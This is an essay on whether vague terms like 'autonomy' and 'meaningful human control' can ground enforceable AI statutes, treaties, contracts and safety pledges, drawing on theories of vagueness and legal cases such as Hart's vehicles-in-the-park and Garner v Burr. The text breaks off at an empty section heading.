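# Can vague terms such as "autonomy" and "meaningful human control" ground enforceable AI commitments?

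## The argument from borderline cases, and what vagueness is

Many existing and proposed rules for artificial intelligence depend on terms with no sharp boundary, such as "autonomy" and "meaningful human control". Both are matters of degree, and nobody can name the exact degree at which a machine becomes autonomous or a person's control over it stops being meaningful. A common objection is that rules that depend on such terms can't be enforced, because people can always find borderline cases.

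Four kinds of commitment face this objection. Legislatures write vague words into statutes, as the European Union did when it included "varying levels of autonomy" in its AI Act's definition of an AI system. States negotiate them into treaties. The draft on lethal autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva proposes "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters story in ThePrint. Companies and government agencies put them into contracts, for instance when a developer sells a model on condition that a human stays in control of certain decisions. Developers also use them in safety frameworks, which are published documents that set out which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them.

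The objection has come up in talks on autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a US State Department spokesman who thought it too early to negotiate a binding treaty and pointed to "basic disagreements" among states about which weapons they were discussing. The same article noted that if the definition of an autonomous weapon is broad enough, an old landmine counts, since it goes off when somebody steps on it and no human decides anything at that moment. Three years later, several states pressed for binding language on human judgment and control, and the United States, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes it, again declined to accept fixed thresholds. Citing the lack of an agreed definition is in tension with resisting a definite line, which leaves it unclear what the complaint about vague words amounts to.

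### The objection in five steps

Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The term has borderline cases: cases in which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts.
2. In a borderline case nobody can know whether the commitment applies.
3. An adjudicator (a court, regulator or arbitrator with authority to settle whether someone broke the commitment) can fairly enforce it only where the people it binds can know beforehand whether it applies.
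4. So no adjudicator can fairly enforce the commitment in its borderline cases.
5. If no adjudicator can fairly enforce a commitment in its borderline cases, no adjudicator can fairly enforce it at all, because no line separates those cases from the clear ones.

If all five steps of the argument from borderline cases hold, nobody can fairly enforce any commitment stated in vague terms. A court can fine a company in a doubtful case, but according to the argument, the fine would be unfair because the company could not have known it would be fined.

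Keil and Poscher's collection *Vagueness and Law* (2016) presents this long-standing concern about fairness as a conflict with the rule of law, because people use determinate law as a guide to what they may do, and judges need it to decide impartially. A judge who settles a case that the law left open also gives the losing side a liability that it did not determinately have when it acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* notes that to some people this looks like retroactive law.

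The argument depends mostly on its last step, though, which is the claim about the missing line. Without that step, the argument shows only that an adjudicator ought to hold back in some cases under a vague commitment, and many defenders of vague laws could accept that. The last step extends the conclusion from some cases to all of them.

### What makes a word vague

Philosophers agree that a vague word allows borderline cases, though they disagree about nearly everything else to do with vagueness. On Paul Grice's definition, the usual starting point, an expression is vague if there are actual or possible cases in which one does not know whether to apply it, and ignorance of the facts is not the reason. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, adds that ignorance of the language must not be the reason either. Someone still learning English may hesitate to call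 a hairless man bald, but that hesitation does not make "bald" vague. In a borderline case, a competent speaker can know a man's exact height and still not know whether to call him tall.

Words with borderline cases usually have two other features. The first is tolerance, which means that a tiny change in the thing described never seems enough to make the word stop applying. Nobody stops being a child overnight, for example, so it seems safe to say that for every number *n*, if a person *n* days old is a child, then a person *n* + 1 days old is a child too. The second is exposure to the sorites paradox, whose name comes from the Greek word for a heap. People lined up by age from one day to 36,500 days form a sorites series, a row of cases that runs from a clear child to a clear non-child in steps too small to matter. Applying the tolerance principle 36,499 times leads to the false conclusion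 that a hundred-year-old is a child.

This report defines vagueness by borderline cases and treats tolerance and the sorites paradox as symptoms of it. Some philosophers define vagueness by the paradox instead, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* gives a good reason for caution. Most theorists think the paradox rests on a mistake that somebody will eventually identify, and "child" would still be vague after that.

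As a contrasting example of a precise term, Endicott cites an Ontario regulation that forbade people in certain districts to catch a bullfrog unless its tibia measured at least five centimetres. The drafters could have written "adult bullfrog" or "large bullfrog" but chose a number instead. Endicott asks how the rule would apply to a frog with one tibia above five centimetres and one below, or to a frog with a curved tibia that measures four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape. The number removed one kind of doubt but left others, which suggests that thresholds alone would not rid AI rules of hard cases.

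Not every case that looks borderline stays that way. Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, describes a judge sorting documents into a relevant pile, an irrelevant pile and an unclear pile in the middle. With more work the judge can move some of the middle pile to one side or the other. Those were relative borderline cases, unclear only until someone used a better method of finding out. The documents that remain after the judge has tried everything are absolute borderline cases. Only for these is it true that nobody can know, and Lanius accepts that it is true of them for everyone, "not even a highly qualified judge" excepted, whichever theory of vagueness turns out to be right. (On one theory every vague word has a hidden sharp boundary. Even its defenders say that we cannot discover where it lies.)

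The second step of the argument therefore applies to fewer cases than it first appears to, because some cases are doubtful only for lack of evidence. For example, a dispute over whether an operator had meaningful control of a system might seem impossible to settle until someone reads the logs and finds that the operator had two seconds to respond and no way to stop it.

The fifth step relies on what philosophers call higher-order vagueness. The term "borderline case" seems to have borderline cases of its own. Twilight, for example, lies between day and night, but we are as unsure when twilight begins as when night does. Endicott makes the same point with hair: if one hair cannot turn a bald man into a man who is not bald, it can hardly turn a clearly bald man into a borderline one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, some philosophers think higher-order vagueness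 is an illusion, and cite as evidence that ordinary speakers never talk about borderline borderline cases. The reply is that repeating "borderline" is confusing, much as repeating "million" is, but still makes sense.

The reply seems good enough for present purposes, and we can probably grant the objector that no line separates clear cases from borderline ones. But concluding that there are no clear cases anyone can act on is much like arguing that a hundred-year-old is a child because no line marks the end of childhood.

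### Other problems that go by the same name

People call rules vague for different reasons, which need different remedies. In everyday use, "vague" most often means not informative enough, which has little to do with borderline cases. Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, recalls telling a benefits officer that both his children were over 21. "That's too vague," the officer replied, because some children stayed eligible for cover until their 26th birthday. "Over 21" has a sharp boundary, but it didn't tell the officer whether the children were still eligible. A company's pledge to carry out "appropriate testing" may be vague in the same way, in which case it needs more detail.

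A word is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. When a taxi driver asks whether to turn left and the passenger says "right", the passenger could mean "correct" or the opposite direction. The driver can clear this up by asking, but vagueness can't be removed this way. A speaker can explain that by "child" she meant a young person and not somebody's offspring, but she cannot make the word literally mean "under eighteen" just by intending it. Some of the disagreement that the State Department spokesman described in 2023 may well have come from ambiguity, with delegations attaching different meanings to one phrase.

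A term is general if it covers many different kinds of case. "Person" covers pianists, retirees and millionaires, but that breadth gives no reason to doubt that any of them is a person. "Prime number" covers infinitely many things and has no borderline cases. Lanius thinks people constantly confuse generality with vagueness, and that much of the praise for vague laws is really praise for general ones. Critics can just as easily make this mistake. A rule about "AI systems" that covers both spam filters and missile guidance is broad, but not necessarily vague.

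Vagueness also differs from dependence on context. Someone invited for five o'clock may comply by arriving at 5:05, while in other circumstances only arriving within seconds of five will do. The requirement changes with the occasion, but it may be quite clear on each one. Nor does fixing the context remove vagueness. Even once we know that "tall" means tall for an eighteenth-century Frenchman, some eighteenth-century Frenchmen are still borderline cases.

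Some words depend on several dimensions. Suppose one job pays better and another has shorter hours. There may be no answer to which is the better job, since pay and hours have no common unit. Endicott counts this as vagueness because one could raise the second job's pay a penny at a time and never find the penny that made it better. Silk, in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, disagrees, arguing that two options can be impossible to rank even when the comparison is not open to a sorites argument. The dispute bears on "autonomy", since one system may run for days within a narrow task while another runs for minutes and picks its own goals. There may be no answer to which is more autonomous, and measuring a single dimension more carefully would not provide one.

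Last, people disagree about values. Two sisters know every figure in their mother's will. One is sure that an equal split is fair, and the other, who nursed their mother for six years, is sure that it is not. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that disputes of this kind are not about borderline cases, because each side thinks its own answer is clear. Endicott is less convinced that these disputes can be separated from borderline cases, since where reasonable people can disagree, a reasonable person can also be in doubt. "Meaningful" is more open to this sort of dispute than "control" is. Two governments could agree on everything a weapon's operator saw and did and still disagree about whether a human should have done more.

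### No vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers' standard example of borderline cases comes from Hart (1958), who imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that we could not communicate with general words unless they had some standard instances that nobody doubts. He called these the core of settled meaning. Around the core lies a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instance and lack others. The facts of a case in the penumbra do not settle whether the word covers it, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding.

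Hart thought that every legal rule has a penumbra of borderline cases. If he was right, the argument from borderline cases applies to far more than AI commitments. It would show that almost no law can be enforced fairly, including "No vehicles in the park" against a man who drives his car across the flower beds. Most people will take that as a sign that something in the five steps is wrong, though it doesn't show which step.

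Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart was arguing against the American legal realists, some of whom spent so much time on difficult appeals that they took all law to be just as uncertain. Disputes that reach a court are a skewed sample, because people seldom pay lawyers to argue about the obvious. Karl Llewellyn, himself a realist, recognized this and compared the relation between litigated cases and ordinary dealings to that between homicidal mania and normal life. Puzzle cases about autonomous weapons are also a skewed sample, because people choose them for being puzzling.

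Lon Fuller challenged Hart's example by asking how the rule would apply to a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out, and Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose. An ambulance coming to fetch an injured person raises a similar doubt. These cases count against the idea that word meaning alone fixes the core, but they do not make the case of the man in the flower beds any harder to judge.

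The size of a term's penumbra depends on whether we count possible borderline cases or only actual ones. A flying carpet would be a borderline case under the ordinance, but it has never come up, whereas bicycles come up every day. Lanius points out that practically every vague word has indefinitely many possible borderline cases, so by that measure no word is vaguer than another. In practice, one term is vaguer than another only if it has more actual borderline cases, and lawmakers have reason to keep that number down. A council that adds a line about bicycles makes its ordinance much less vague in this sense, even though a flying carpet would still be a borderline case.

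The usual objection to AI commitments is that one can always find a possible hard case. This is true, but it is equally true of "vehicle". To show that "autonomy" is an unusually bad term, a critic would need to show that many of the systems people actually build and use are borderline cases. This could turn out to be so. Endicott warns that calling the unclear region a fringe makes it sound trivial, and he thinks that for comparisons such as "better", every option in a real set may be a borderline case. Hart also observed that human invention keeps producing new variants on familiar things, and AI developers produce them faster than most. But how many real systems are borderline is an empirical question, and the answer differs by term and by year.

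### Who enforces a commitment, and how

In conversation, we can usually leave a vague word's borderline cases undecided. Two friends who disagree about whether a man is bald don't have to settle the question. A legal system has to give someone the authority to settle such disputes, and who that is depends on the kind of commitment.

A public authority can impose consequences on anyone who breaks a statute, such as a fine, an order to withdraw a product or, for crimes, a prison sentence. Often a regulator decides first and a court makes the final decision. The people a statute binds may not have agreed to its wording, so the demand for fair warning is strongest for statutes.

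Contracts differ on this point. Hart contrasted criminal law, which tells people what to do whether they wish it or not, with rules that give people a way to bind themselves if they want to. The parties to a contract choose their own words, and they can often choose who settles their disputes by naming an arbitrator, a private judge, instead of a court. Enforcement means that the injured side can recover money, walk away from the deal or sometimes get an order that the other side perform. A company that agreed to "appropriate human oversight" could have asked for more precise wording, so it is harder for it to complain of unfair surprise.

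Treaties have the weakest means of enforcement. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if they have consented to its jurisdiction, and many arms agreements leave questions of compliance largely to meetings of the member states. Unless a state has written the treaty into its own law, where its courts can apply it, enforcement consists mostly of protest, sanctions and damage to the state's reputation. The people who apply a treaty's words are often far from any court. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the Geneva draft or something stronger, and singled out a paragraph that calls for oversight by a "responsible chain of command". Under a text like that, a military officer would be the first person to decide what counts as human control.

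By default, a company that publishes a pledge also judges whether it has kept it, and can rewrite the pledge when it becomes inconvenient. But a consumer-protection agency may treat a broken public promise as deception, investors may sue over a misleading statement, or a statute may require the company to follow its own framework. If none of these applies, more precise wording would help journalists and employees spot a breach, but no outsider would have the power to rule that one had occurred.

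## The heap paradox applied to a legal rule

Philosophers usually state the sorites paradox with heaps of sand or bald heads, but Endicott gives it a legal form in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on law and language. Suppose that driving on bald tyres counts as careless driving, and that no law says how thin the tread has to be before a tyre is bald. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber will not make a tyre bald if it wasn't already. So a tyre that has lost one molecule is not bald, and neither is a tyre that has lost two. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that no tyre ever goes bald, so nobody can break the rule against careless driving by driving on bald tyres.

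The conclusion is absurd, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the reasoning. Each premise looks true, and logicians normally accept this form of argument.

Lawmakers can avoid a vague word like "bald" by setting a tread depth in millimetres, but Endicott argues that they can't avoid the heap paradox by forbidding something more abstract, such as "careless" driving. He rejects Dworkin's view that abstract legal words are not vague, because somebody still has to apply the standard of care to worn tyres. The reasons why worn tyres are dangerous do not single out any one molecule of rubber, and a theory of careless driving would be a bad one if it made one molecule the difference between lawful and unlawful driving. "Meaningful" is abstract in the same way as "careless", so the paradox applies to it too.

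### Six hundred seconds

Suppose a lender promises that a person will keep meaningful control over every loan refusal its AI system proposes. A reviewer looks at each file for *n* seconds, then approves or overturns the refusal. Everything else that affects her control, including her training and what she can see on the screen, stays the same. At 600 seconds, she reads the whole file and checks the system's reasons. At 0 seconds, she approves the refusal without opening the file.

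The argument then runs as follows:

1. 600 seconds of review gives the reviewer meaningful control.
2. For every *n*, if *n* seconds gives her meaningful control, so does *n* − 1.
3. So 0 seconds of review gives her meaningful control.

If this were right, the lender could never break its promise by hurrying the reviewer. The one-second principle in line 2 also applies in the other direction. Since 0 seconds is not enough, 1 second is not enough, and so on up to 600 seconds, which means the lender could never keep its promise.

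The principle therefore looks false, and we can see this without going through the steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness, the logician George Boolos noticed that a principle of this kind also implies ludicrous conditionals. Here it implies that if 600 seconds is enough, 0 seconds is enough.

But in ordinary logic, rejecting the principle that one second never matters means accepting that some particular second does. Perhaps 43 seconds gives the reviewer meaningful control and 42 does not. Most people find such a cutoff about as hard to believe as the paradox. Theories of vagueness are largely attempts to avoid this result or make it easier to accept.

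### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen, accept the result. They think there is a last second at which the reviewer has meaningful control, and that vagueness is our ignorance of which second it is.

Williamson explains the ignorance by a "margin for error." The way people use the phrase "meaningful control" fixes its boundary, but how it does so is very hard to trace. Suppose the boundary is at 43 seconds. Had people talked slightly differently, it would have been at 44 or 40. Someone who says that 43 seconds is enough is right only by luck, so they do not know that it is enough. Someone who says that 600 seconds is enough does not depend on luck, because no slight change in usage would have made them wrong. On this theory, a case is borderline if it is too near the hidden boundary for anyone to know which side it is on, and clear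 if it is far enough away. Sorensen instead holds that a borderline statement is true or false but nothing in the world makes it so, which leaves an investigator nothing to discover.

Williamson's main argument for this view is that the alternative leads to a contradiction. Hunt (2016), in *What the Epistemic Account of Vagueness Means for Legal Interpretation*, applies the argument to a legal duty to give "reasonable assistance", and it carries over easily to the lender. Suppose that "43 seconds gives meaningful control" is neither true nor false. The sentence is true if 43 seconds gives meaningful control, and false if it does not. Since the sentence is not true, 43 seconds does not give meaningful control. But since it is also not false, it is not the case that 43 seconds does not give meaningful control, which is a contradiction. To avoid it, rival theorists have to reject either the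 link between a sentence's truth and the fact it states or some part of ordinary logic.

Epistemicists can also explain why the one-second principle is tempting. If control ends at exactly one of the 600 steps, the chances for each step must add up to 1, so they average 1/600. It would therefore be sensible to bet against any particular step. The mistake is to round every chance down to zero, which would imply that control never ends.

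Even so, most philosophers find hidden boundaries hard to accept. Schiffer (2015), in *Philosophical and Jurisprudential Issues of Vagueness*, objects that whatever gives words their meaning is extremely unlikely to fix that meaning more finely than any scientific instrument could measure. Hunt raises a problem specific to law. If the right legal answer depends partly on moral principles, as it does in a theory like Dworkin's, a judge's ignorance can't only be about how people use words. To know whether 43 seconds is enough, the judge would also have to know how much it matters that a lender wrongly refuses somebody a loan.

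### Many boundaries at once

Kit Fine's theory, supervaluationism, starts from the idea that nobody has decided where meaningful control ends, and that we could draw the line in many places without misusing the words. Suppose, for illustration, that a competent speaker could set the minimum time at any whole number of seconds from 20 to 120. There are then 101 ways to make the phrase precise. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

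Six hundred seconds is enough and five seconds is too little however we make the phrase precise, so both are clear cases. Sixty seconds is borderline because it is enough under some precise definitions and too little under others.

On this account, it is true that one second makes the difference somewhere, because control ends at some point on every sharpening. The one-second principle is therefore false. But the cutoff varies between sharpenings, so no statement that names a particular one, such as "control ends at 43 seconds", is true. Each one-second step between 120 and 20 seconds ends control on exactly one of the 101 sharpenings, which may be why no single step seems to make the difference.

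Critics find this evasive, because the supervaluationist asserts that there is a threshold but, when asked where it is, says there isn't really one. A court might still like that the theory makes "Either the reviewer had meaningful control or she did not" true even at 60 seconds, since it holds on every sharpening. A judge who has to find for one side or the other is therefore not relying on a false choice.

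Fine has since changed his mind about borderline cases. On the view he published in 2020, a case is borderline only as part of a range of cases, not on its own. Someone who goes through the whole series has to suspend judgment somewhere, but there is no particular review time at which they have to do it.

### Degrees of truth

Degree theorists replace plain truth and falsity with a scale from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). The simplest way to apply this to the lender is to treat "*n* seconds gives meaningful control" as true to degree *n*/600. The claim is then completely true at 600 seconds, half true at 300 and completely false at 0.

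Next we need a rule for "if" sentences. On the usual one, which comes from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, an "if" sentence falls short of full truth by however much truth drops between its first part and its second. For the first step of the series, "if 600 seconds is enough, then 599 is", this gives:

1 − (600/600 − 599/600) = 1 − 1/600 ≈ 0.998

Every later step is true to the same degree, but the shortfalls of 1/600 add up. After 300 steps, the argument guarantees its conclusion only to degree 1 − 300/600, or 0.5. After 600 steps, the guarantee falls to 0, so a series of almost perfectly true steps leads from full truth to complete falsity.

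This is probably the neatest explanation of why the paradox fools people. We treat 0.998 as if it were 1, which is harmless over a few steps but causes a large error over 600. The straight-line decline from 600 to 0 seconds is only a simplification. If all the loss of truth came between 120 and 20 seconds, only those 100 steps would matter, each would be true to degree 0.99, and every review longer than two minutes would be a perfectly clear case.

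Under the theory, there must also be a precise point at which a statement stops being wholly true and becomes very slightly less than true, and that looks like another hidden boundary. R. M. Sainsbury said of these extra boundaries that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The straight-line version also makes the sentence "the reviewer has meaningful control and she does not have it" half true at 300 seconds, though most of us would call it simply false.

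### A boundary that moves

Contextualists think the boundary of a vague term such as "meaningful human control" shifts a little with the conversation, particularly when somebody compares two neighbouring cases. On their view, looking for the boundary between 43 and 42 seconds makes us treat the two alike, so we never find it there.

Suppose someone names the colours in a row of patches that runs from blue to green, then goes back the other way. Diana Raffman's version of the theory predicts that on the way back she will keep saying "green" for some patches she first called "blue". Raffman and two psychologists ran the experiment and found this. An auditor working down from 600-second reviews might likewise stop calling them meaningful at 40 seconds and, on the way back up, not start again until 70.

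Stewart Shapiro holds that competent speakers may judge a borderline case either way, and that their judgment makes what they say true, provided their listeners accept it. Soames (2023) takes a similar position in *The Possibility of Partial Definition*, where he describes a vague word as having some rules that are sufficient for it to apply and others that are sufficient for it not to apply, with a gap between them. Soames (2003) traced the gap to the way we learn a word such as "blue". The rules for the word are the ones that nearly all speakers accept in any context, and these do not cover every shade. On this account, 60 seconds may fall in the gap for "meaningful control", and speakers can extend the phrase to cover it or decline to, depending on their purposes.

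Jason Stanley objects to contextualism because a speaker can keep the context fixed. In the sentence "If 600 seconds is enough, then 599 is too, and then 598 is too", continued down to 0, "enough" occurs only once, so its meaning cannot change halfway through. Yet the paradox seems as strong as before. This is a serious difficulty for Soames, who thinks that vague words literally work like "here" and "tomorrow", but less serious for contextualists who only draw an analogy.

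Nobody in this group thinks that context can shift a vague term's boundaries without limit. Schiffer, who also thinks that borderline regions shift from one utterance to the next, says that "tall man", taken literally, has to be true of a man two metres tall and false of one who is 1.7 metres, whoever is speaking. By the same reasoning, a lender could successfully argue that 60 seconds is enough in one setting and lose in another, but no ordinary setting would make approving unopened files count as meaningful control.

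### No clear cases at all

The theories so far all agree with common sense that 600 seconds of review gives meaningful control and 0 seconds does not. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his nihilist days, Peter Unger held that vague words, strictly speaking, apply to nothing. On his view there are no children, though it is useful to talk as if there were. The 600-second series therefore goes wrong at the start, because no amount of review, whether 600 seconds or a year, gives anybody meaningful control.

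The view that vague terms are incoherent gives no reason to single out commitments about AI. A critic of those commitments could use it to argue that nobody could ever keep the lender's promise, but the same argument would apply to traffic law and child protection, which rely on vague terms such as "vehicle", "child" and "careless". Endicott makes the general point that if vague terms are incoherent, then vague laws probably are too, and vague laws are an important part of every legal system.

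Unger's view also undermines the critic's own case. "Fair" and "enforce" have borderline cases, so on his view nothing is unfair and nobody enforces anything. The encyclopedia makes a similar point against the logician Gottlob Frege, who thought vague words incoherent. "Vague" is itself vague, so if Frege was right, his own claim was incoherent. Unger also allowed that it is useful to talk as if there were children, so a court could presumably talk as if the lender had broken its promise, and fine it.

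### Enforcing only the clear cases

A natural compromise would be to penalize the lender only for clear breaches. Joel Feinberg proposed something similar for the duty to rescue. He separated rescues that plainly involve no unreasonable risk or cost from those that plainly do, left a large uncertain area between them, and suggested holding nobody liable in that area.

Hunt tests the idea on an imaginary defendant, Jane, a philosophy student who wades a few yards into a shallow lake towards a drowning child and then turns back. The law requires her to give reasonable assistance. Jane argues that one step into the water is not too much to ask, that one more step never makes a moral difference, and that the law would therefore have to demand 500 steps, which is absurd. Feinberg would let Jane off if she turned back in the uncertain area, but it is hard to say where that area begins. If it is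 clearly reasonable to expect someone to wade 20 yards, it seems just as clearly reasonable to expect 20 yards and one step.

This is higher-order vagueness, and the lender's promise has the same problem. Suppose a regulator decides to act only when the review is clearly too short. Zero seconds is clearly too short, and if *n* seconds is clearly too short, *n* + 1 seconds seems clearly too short as well. The paradox recurs with "clearly too short" in place of "meaningful". Adding a buffer zone between compliance and breach therefore creates two unclear boundaries where there was one.

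Each theory has its own version of the problem. The supervaluationist example above let speakers set the minimum anywhere from 20 to 120 seconds, but nobody could say why 120 was acceptable and 121 was not. For epistemicists, our knowledge of what we know is limited, so an inspector may know that a review was too short without being able to know that she knows it. Soames concedes that the problem arises in criminal law, where a rule of leniency may tell courts to convict only in clear cases. He notes that the court still has to judge what counts as a clear case, and that this judgment has borderline cases too.

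Endicott's example of the million raves shows how the heap paradox affects a judge (retold in Weber 2019, *The relevance of philosophical theories of vagueness to legal interpretation*). In the example, the law forbids playing music in public so loudly that it seriously distresses the neighbours. A million organizers each hold a rave, each imperceptibly quieter than the one before, from deafening to barely audible. The judge clearly should convict the first organizer and acquit the last, but wherever she stops convicting, she will treat two people differently for practically identical conduct. Telling her to acquit whenever the law is indeterminate does not help, because no fact settles where the indeterminate cases begin.

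So a policy of enforcing only the clear cases can't supply a sharp line, but it can still be a good policy. The regulator will penalize the lender for 0-second reviews, leave it alone at 60 seconds, and perhaps be unsure at 15. The policy moves the doubtful region closer to the plain breaches and spares companies whose conduct is merely debatable. Feinberg seems to have expected no more than this, since he thought a well-drafted statute could let juries decide where reasonable doubts begin. The regulator could also draw a sharp line by announcing a 30-second minimum, but that would be a new rule, because nobody could have worked out the number from the word "meaningful".

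### What is left of the argument

The second step of the argument from borderline cases was that nobody can know whether the commitment applies in a borderline case. The theories mostly support this. Epistemicists say that there is an answer but we cannot know it, and supervaluationists say that there is no answer to know. Degree theorists might accept that we can know roughly how true it is that 60 seconds is enough, but not that we can know it is true.

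Contextualism gives the critic less support. If speakers can settle a borderline case by how they judge it, then a body with the authority to rule on the lender's promise can settle it too, and after the ruling everybody can know the answer. The second step would then hold only until someone has ruled. That step also moves rather quickly from a claim about a word to a claim about a commitment. Silk insists that how vague a law's words are is a separate question from how indeterminate the law is. Even if nobody can know from the word alone whether "meaningful" applies to a 60-second review, the purpose of the promise or an earlier decision may make it fairly plain what the lender has to do.

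The fifth step, which uses the lack of a sharp line to extend the unfairness from borderline cases to all cases, is much weaker. For the lender, the argument is that penalizing a 60-second review would be unfair, and that if penalizing a review of *n* seconds is unfair, so is penalizing one of *n* − 1 seconds. It would follow that penalizing a review of zero seconds is unfair. This is the heap paradox with "unfair to penalize" in place of "meaningful", so it has whatever flaw the 600-second series has.

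On every theory above except Unger's, approving unopened files clearly breaches the promise, even though nobody can say at what review time the clear breaches end. So if vague terms are coherent, the fifth step fails. If they are incoherent, as Unger holds, then no law written in ordinary words can be broken, and the critic has no special complaint about AI.

A weaker claim is still true. Vague commitments have no sharp boundary, so an adjudicator will sometimes be unsure whether a breach is clear enough to penalize fairly. A lender could reasonably complain of this drawback if its reviewers take 15 seconds on a file, but not if they never open it.

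### Two parks

Soames thinks it matters to lawyers which theory of vagueness is true, even if many theories agree about the clear cases. In a 2012 chapter that Silk quotes at length, Soames imagined two parks that both have Hart's rule against vehicles. In one, the council wanted to stop cars and motorcycles from polluting the air. In the other, crowded paths had led to accidents. Someone then rides into each park on a skateboard, which Soames considers a borderline case of a vehicle.

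Soames thinks the judge should allow the skateboard in the polluted park, where it does no harm, and forbid it in the crowded one. On his theory, both rulings can be right because the rules for the word "vehicle" do not cover skateboards. The existing law therefore gives no answer, and the judge may fill the gap by looking at what the council was trying to do. Legislators often can't foresee such cases or agree about them, and a vague word lets them leave the decision to someone who will know the facts. Soames considers this a large part of why vague words are useful in law.

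Soames argues that epistemicism would prevent judges from using a rule's purpose to decide borderline cases. If "vehicle" has a hidden boundary, the council's rule already either covers skateboards or excludes them, and a judge's first duty is to apply the law as it most probably stands. A skateboard is more like a car than it is like things that are clearly not vehicles, so it is probably a vehicle. The judge would then have to forbid it in both parks, whatever the council intended. Soames counts this against epistemicism because judges do consider purpose, and should.

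Silk replies that Soames has overlooked the epistemicist view that a word's use fixes its boundary, and that slightly different use would have put the boundary somewhere else. A council's purpose in using the word "vehicle" may well be part of the word's use. If so, skateboards could fall on different sides of the boundary in the polluted park and the crowded one. Evidence about the council's purpose would then be evidence about what its rule already meant, and an epistemicist judge could give different rulings in the two parks without changing the rule.

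Weber disputes a different part of the argument, the claim that a skateboard is probably a vehicle. Even if a bicycle is more like a car than a skateboard is, we can't tell how near either is to the boundary, because we don't know where the borderline region starts or stops. We also have no reason to think that each possible boundary is equally likely to be the real one. Weber adds that judges are well placed to decide such cases because they know what is happening in the park, which they would know whether or not the word had a hidden boundary.

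Together these replies are enough to answer Soames, and neither of them requires anyone to believe in hidden boundaries.

Whichever theory is true, the comparison between the two parks also applies to the lender. Suppose one lender promised meaningful control so that a person would catch the system's mistakes, and another promised it so that a named employee would answer for every refusal. Forty-five seconds may be too short to find a mistake in a file but long enough for someone to take responsibility for the decision, so the same words and review time could lead to different rulings.

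Schiffer has held since 2001 that theories of vagueness have "nothing to offer jurisprudential concerns about vagueness". It does not help a judge deciding a borderline case to learn that Łukasiewicz's logic is correct, or that the case has a right answer nobody can know. She needs to know what she ought to do, which is a question about values that a theory of vagueness does not answer.

Kent Greenawalt objected that a theory might still affect how hard a judge works. A judge who believes every case has a right answer may keep studying the legal materials, while one who believes the law sometimes gives no answer may stop sooner and turn to other considerations. Schiffer replied that both judges have the same reason to study the materials, since neither can tell that a case is borderline until she has done so. Once both have concluded that the case is borderline, the first judge would be irrational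 to keep looking for an answer she thinks nobody can find.

Schiffer later allowed that some general facts about vagueness matter to law. A word's borderline region shifts from one use to another, and speakers don't know exactly where it lies in their own use. He uses this against textualism, the doctrine that judges should go only by what a legal text meant when it was written. That meaning, he argues, will often fail to settle the case. Weber replies that judges can discover this from experience, without a theory to explain it.

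Schiffer and Weber seem right about the theories they discuss. Lawyers can ignore the choice between those theories because the clear cases are the same under all of them. But Weber's survey leaves out Unger's theory that vague terms apply to nothing. If that were true, judges would have no clear cases to start from.

Silk points out that if vagueness threatens the rule of law, it does so on any theory of vagueness. Even if the law had a definite answer all along, that doesn't help a lender fined for 45-second reviews if nobody could have told it what the answer was.

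## How judges decide cases the words do not settle

A court has to decide the cases that come before it, including borderline ones. If a customer sues the lender over a 45-second review, the judge must find for one of them, even if the word "meaningful" does not settle the case. If the lender loses, it can complain that the judge invented the liability after the event. This complaint is the main reason the fourth step of the argument from borderline cases is persuasive, and legal philosophers have answered it in very different ways.

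### A chicken coop on iron wheels

Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it along a road with his tractor. British law made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on a road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates who tried Burr acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle.

The appeal court disagreed in *Garner v Burr* (1951). The Lord Chief Justice accepted that a dictionary would describe a vehicle primarily as a wheeled means of carrying people or goods, and that the magistrates had not found that there was anything in the coop. But one aim of the law was to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels can damage. In his view, "the Act is clearly aimed at anything which will run on wheels" behind a tractor or another motor vehicle. The court sent the case back with instructions to convict.

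In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Endicott sees a tension in the case between two legal principles. One is that courts should read a statute as creating a crime only if it does so unequivocally. The other is that courts should pursue Parliament's purposes in passing the statute. We do not have the magistrates' reasons, but Endicott presumes they gave more weight to the first principle. They could respect Parliament's aim and still read the ban narrowly, since a coop is not undeniably a vehicle. The appeal court thought the aim was clear enough to justify a conviction, even if someone could reasonably say that a coop is not a vehicle.

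The Lord Chief Justice held that the coop was a vehicle for the purposes of this Act. He based the decision on the word "vehicle", though he could have said that Burr was guilty whatever the word means because iron wheels damage roads. A tax on vehicles and a rule that vehicles must keep to the left would each have raised a different question. A farmer could sensibly say that his coop is a vehicle under the keep-left rule but not under the tax.

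According to Endicott, the law settled the case only if all the legal considerations that the judges had a duty to take into account, put together, demanded one answer. If they did not, the conviction was lawful, but a decision to uphold the acquittal would have been lawful too. Neither the Lord Chief Justice's confidence nor the two courts' disagreement shows whether the law was settled, since a confident judge can be mistaken and one of the courts may have been wrong.

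The ruling set a precedent, so later farmers with wheeled coops could find out how the law applied to them. Burr could not use it because he had driven down the road before the court ruled.

### What courts have besides the words

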